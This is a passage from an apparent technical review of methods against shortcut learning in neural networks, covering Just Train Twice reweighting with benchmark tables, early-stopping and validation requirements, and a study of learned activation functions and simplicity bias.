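The method brought no clear benefit on a larger task. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures, joined their features and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR100. Accuracy was 30.4% when the networks came from successive rounds and 29.8% when they differed only in their random seeds. The networks' internal features were about equally similar in both groups. Yunis suspects that the later networks relearned the old features in a rearranged form, which satisfies the constraint without adding information. Training for dissimilar internal features instead gave an accuracy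 of 35.7%.

### Using early mistakes to find the minority

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) change how much each example counts. They train a first network for a limited time and record which training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second network on the full training set, with those examples repeated many times. The method relies on the assumption that networks learn shortcuts first, so the early mistakes are mostly minority examples. It needs no group labels for the training set.

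The table gives test accuracies, with GroupDRO, which does use those labels, for comparison.

| Data | Plain: worst group | Just Train Twice: worst group | GroupDRO: worst group | Plain: average | Just Train Twice: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
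| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The assumption holds only roughly. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of all its mistakes. It also misclassified many waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are rare in the training set, even though the shortcut gives the correct answer for these images. When Liu and colleagues stopped giving these images extra weight, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the gain therefore comes from balancing the two classes rather than from correcting the shortcut.

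Training of the first network also has to stop at the right time. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and shorter or longer training gave worse results. A network that trains for too long memorises the minority examples and leaves few mistakes to learn from. These results agree with LaBonte and Muthukumar's warning against stopping before the network has learned the shortcut, and with Qiu and colleagues' finding that no stopping time works well when a network learns both features at once.

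Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the other settings using a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy to choose them instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Both figures are lower than the table's figures for plain training, which they had tuned for worst-group accuracy. The labelled set can be small (about 120 images were enough on Waterbirds), but someone must already know what the shortcut is to label the groups.

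Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that reweighting stops helping once a large network fits every example. The second network may therefore do well on the minority partly because it doesn't fit its training set completely.

### The simple feature is often the right one

Each of these methods helps only if the feature it weakens is the wrong one. Projected gradient descent removes the dominant feature, even if it is a core feature. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to early mistakes, and in a data set with labelling errors these would include images that the first network classified correctly but whose labels are wrong. The extra weight would push the second network harder to memorise those wrong labels.

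Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, examined when a preference for simple functions is useful. They searched for the activation function that gave the best results on held-out data. The shape of this function strongly affects how complex a function the network tends to learn. For image classification, a search that started from the ReLU ended at a smooth version of it and improved accuracy very little. On regression tasks and many tabular data sets, other shapes led to more complex learned functions and clearly better accuracy. The best level of complexity varied across the tabular data sets.

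Teney and colleagues also searched for activation functions on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. An ordinary ReLU network again relied on the digit. One learned activation function shifted the network towards the photograph and another towards the digit. To find each one, they used validation images in which only the chosen half predicted the label, so they had to decide in advance which feature was correct. Even with the activation function chosen for photographs, the network came to rely mainly on the digit if training continued long enough.
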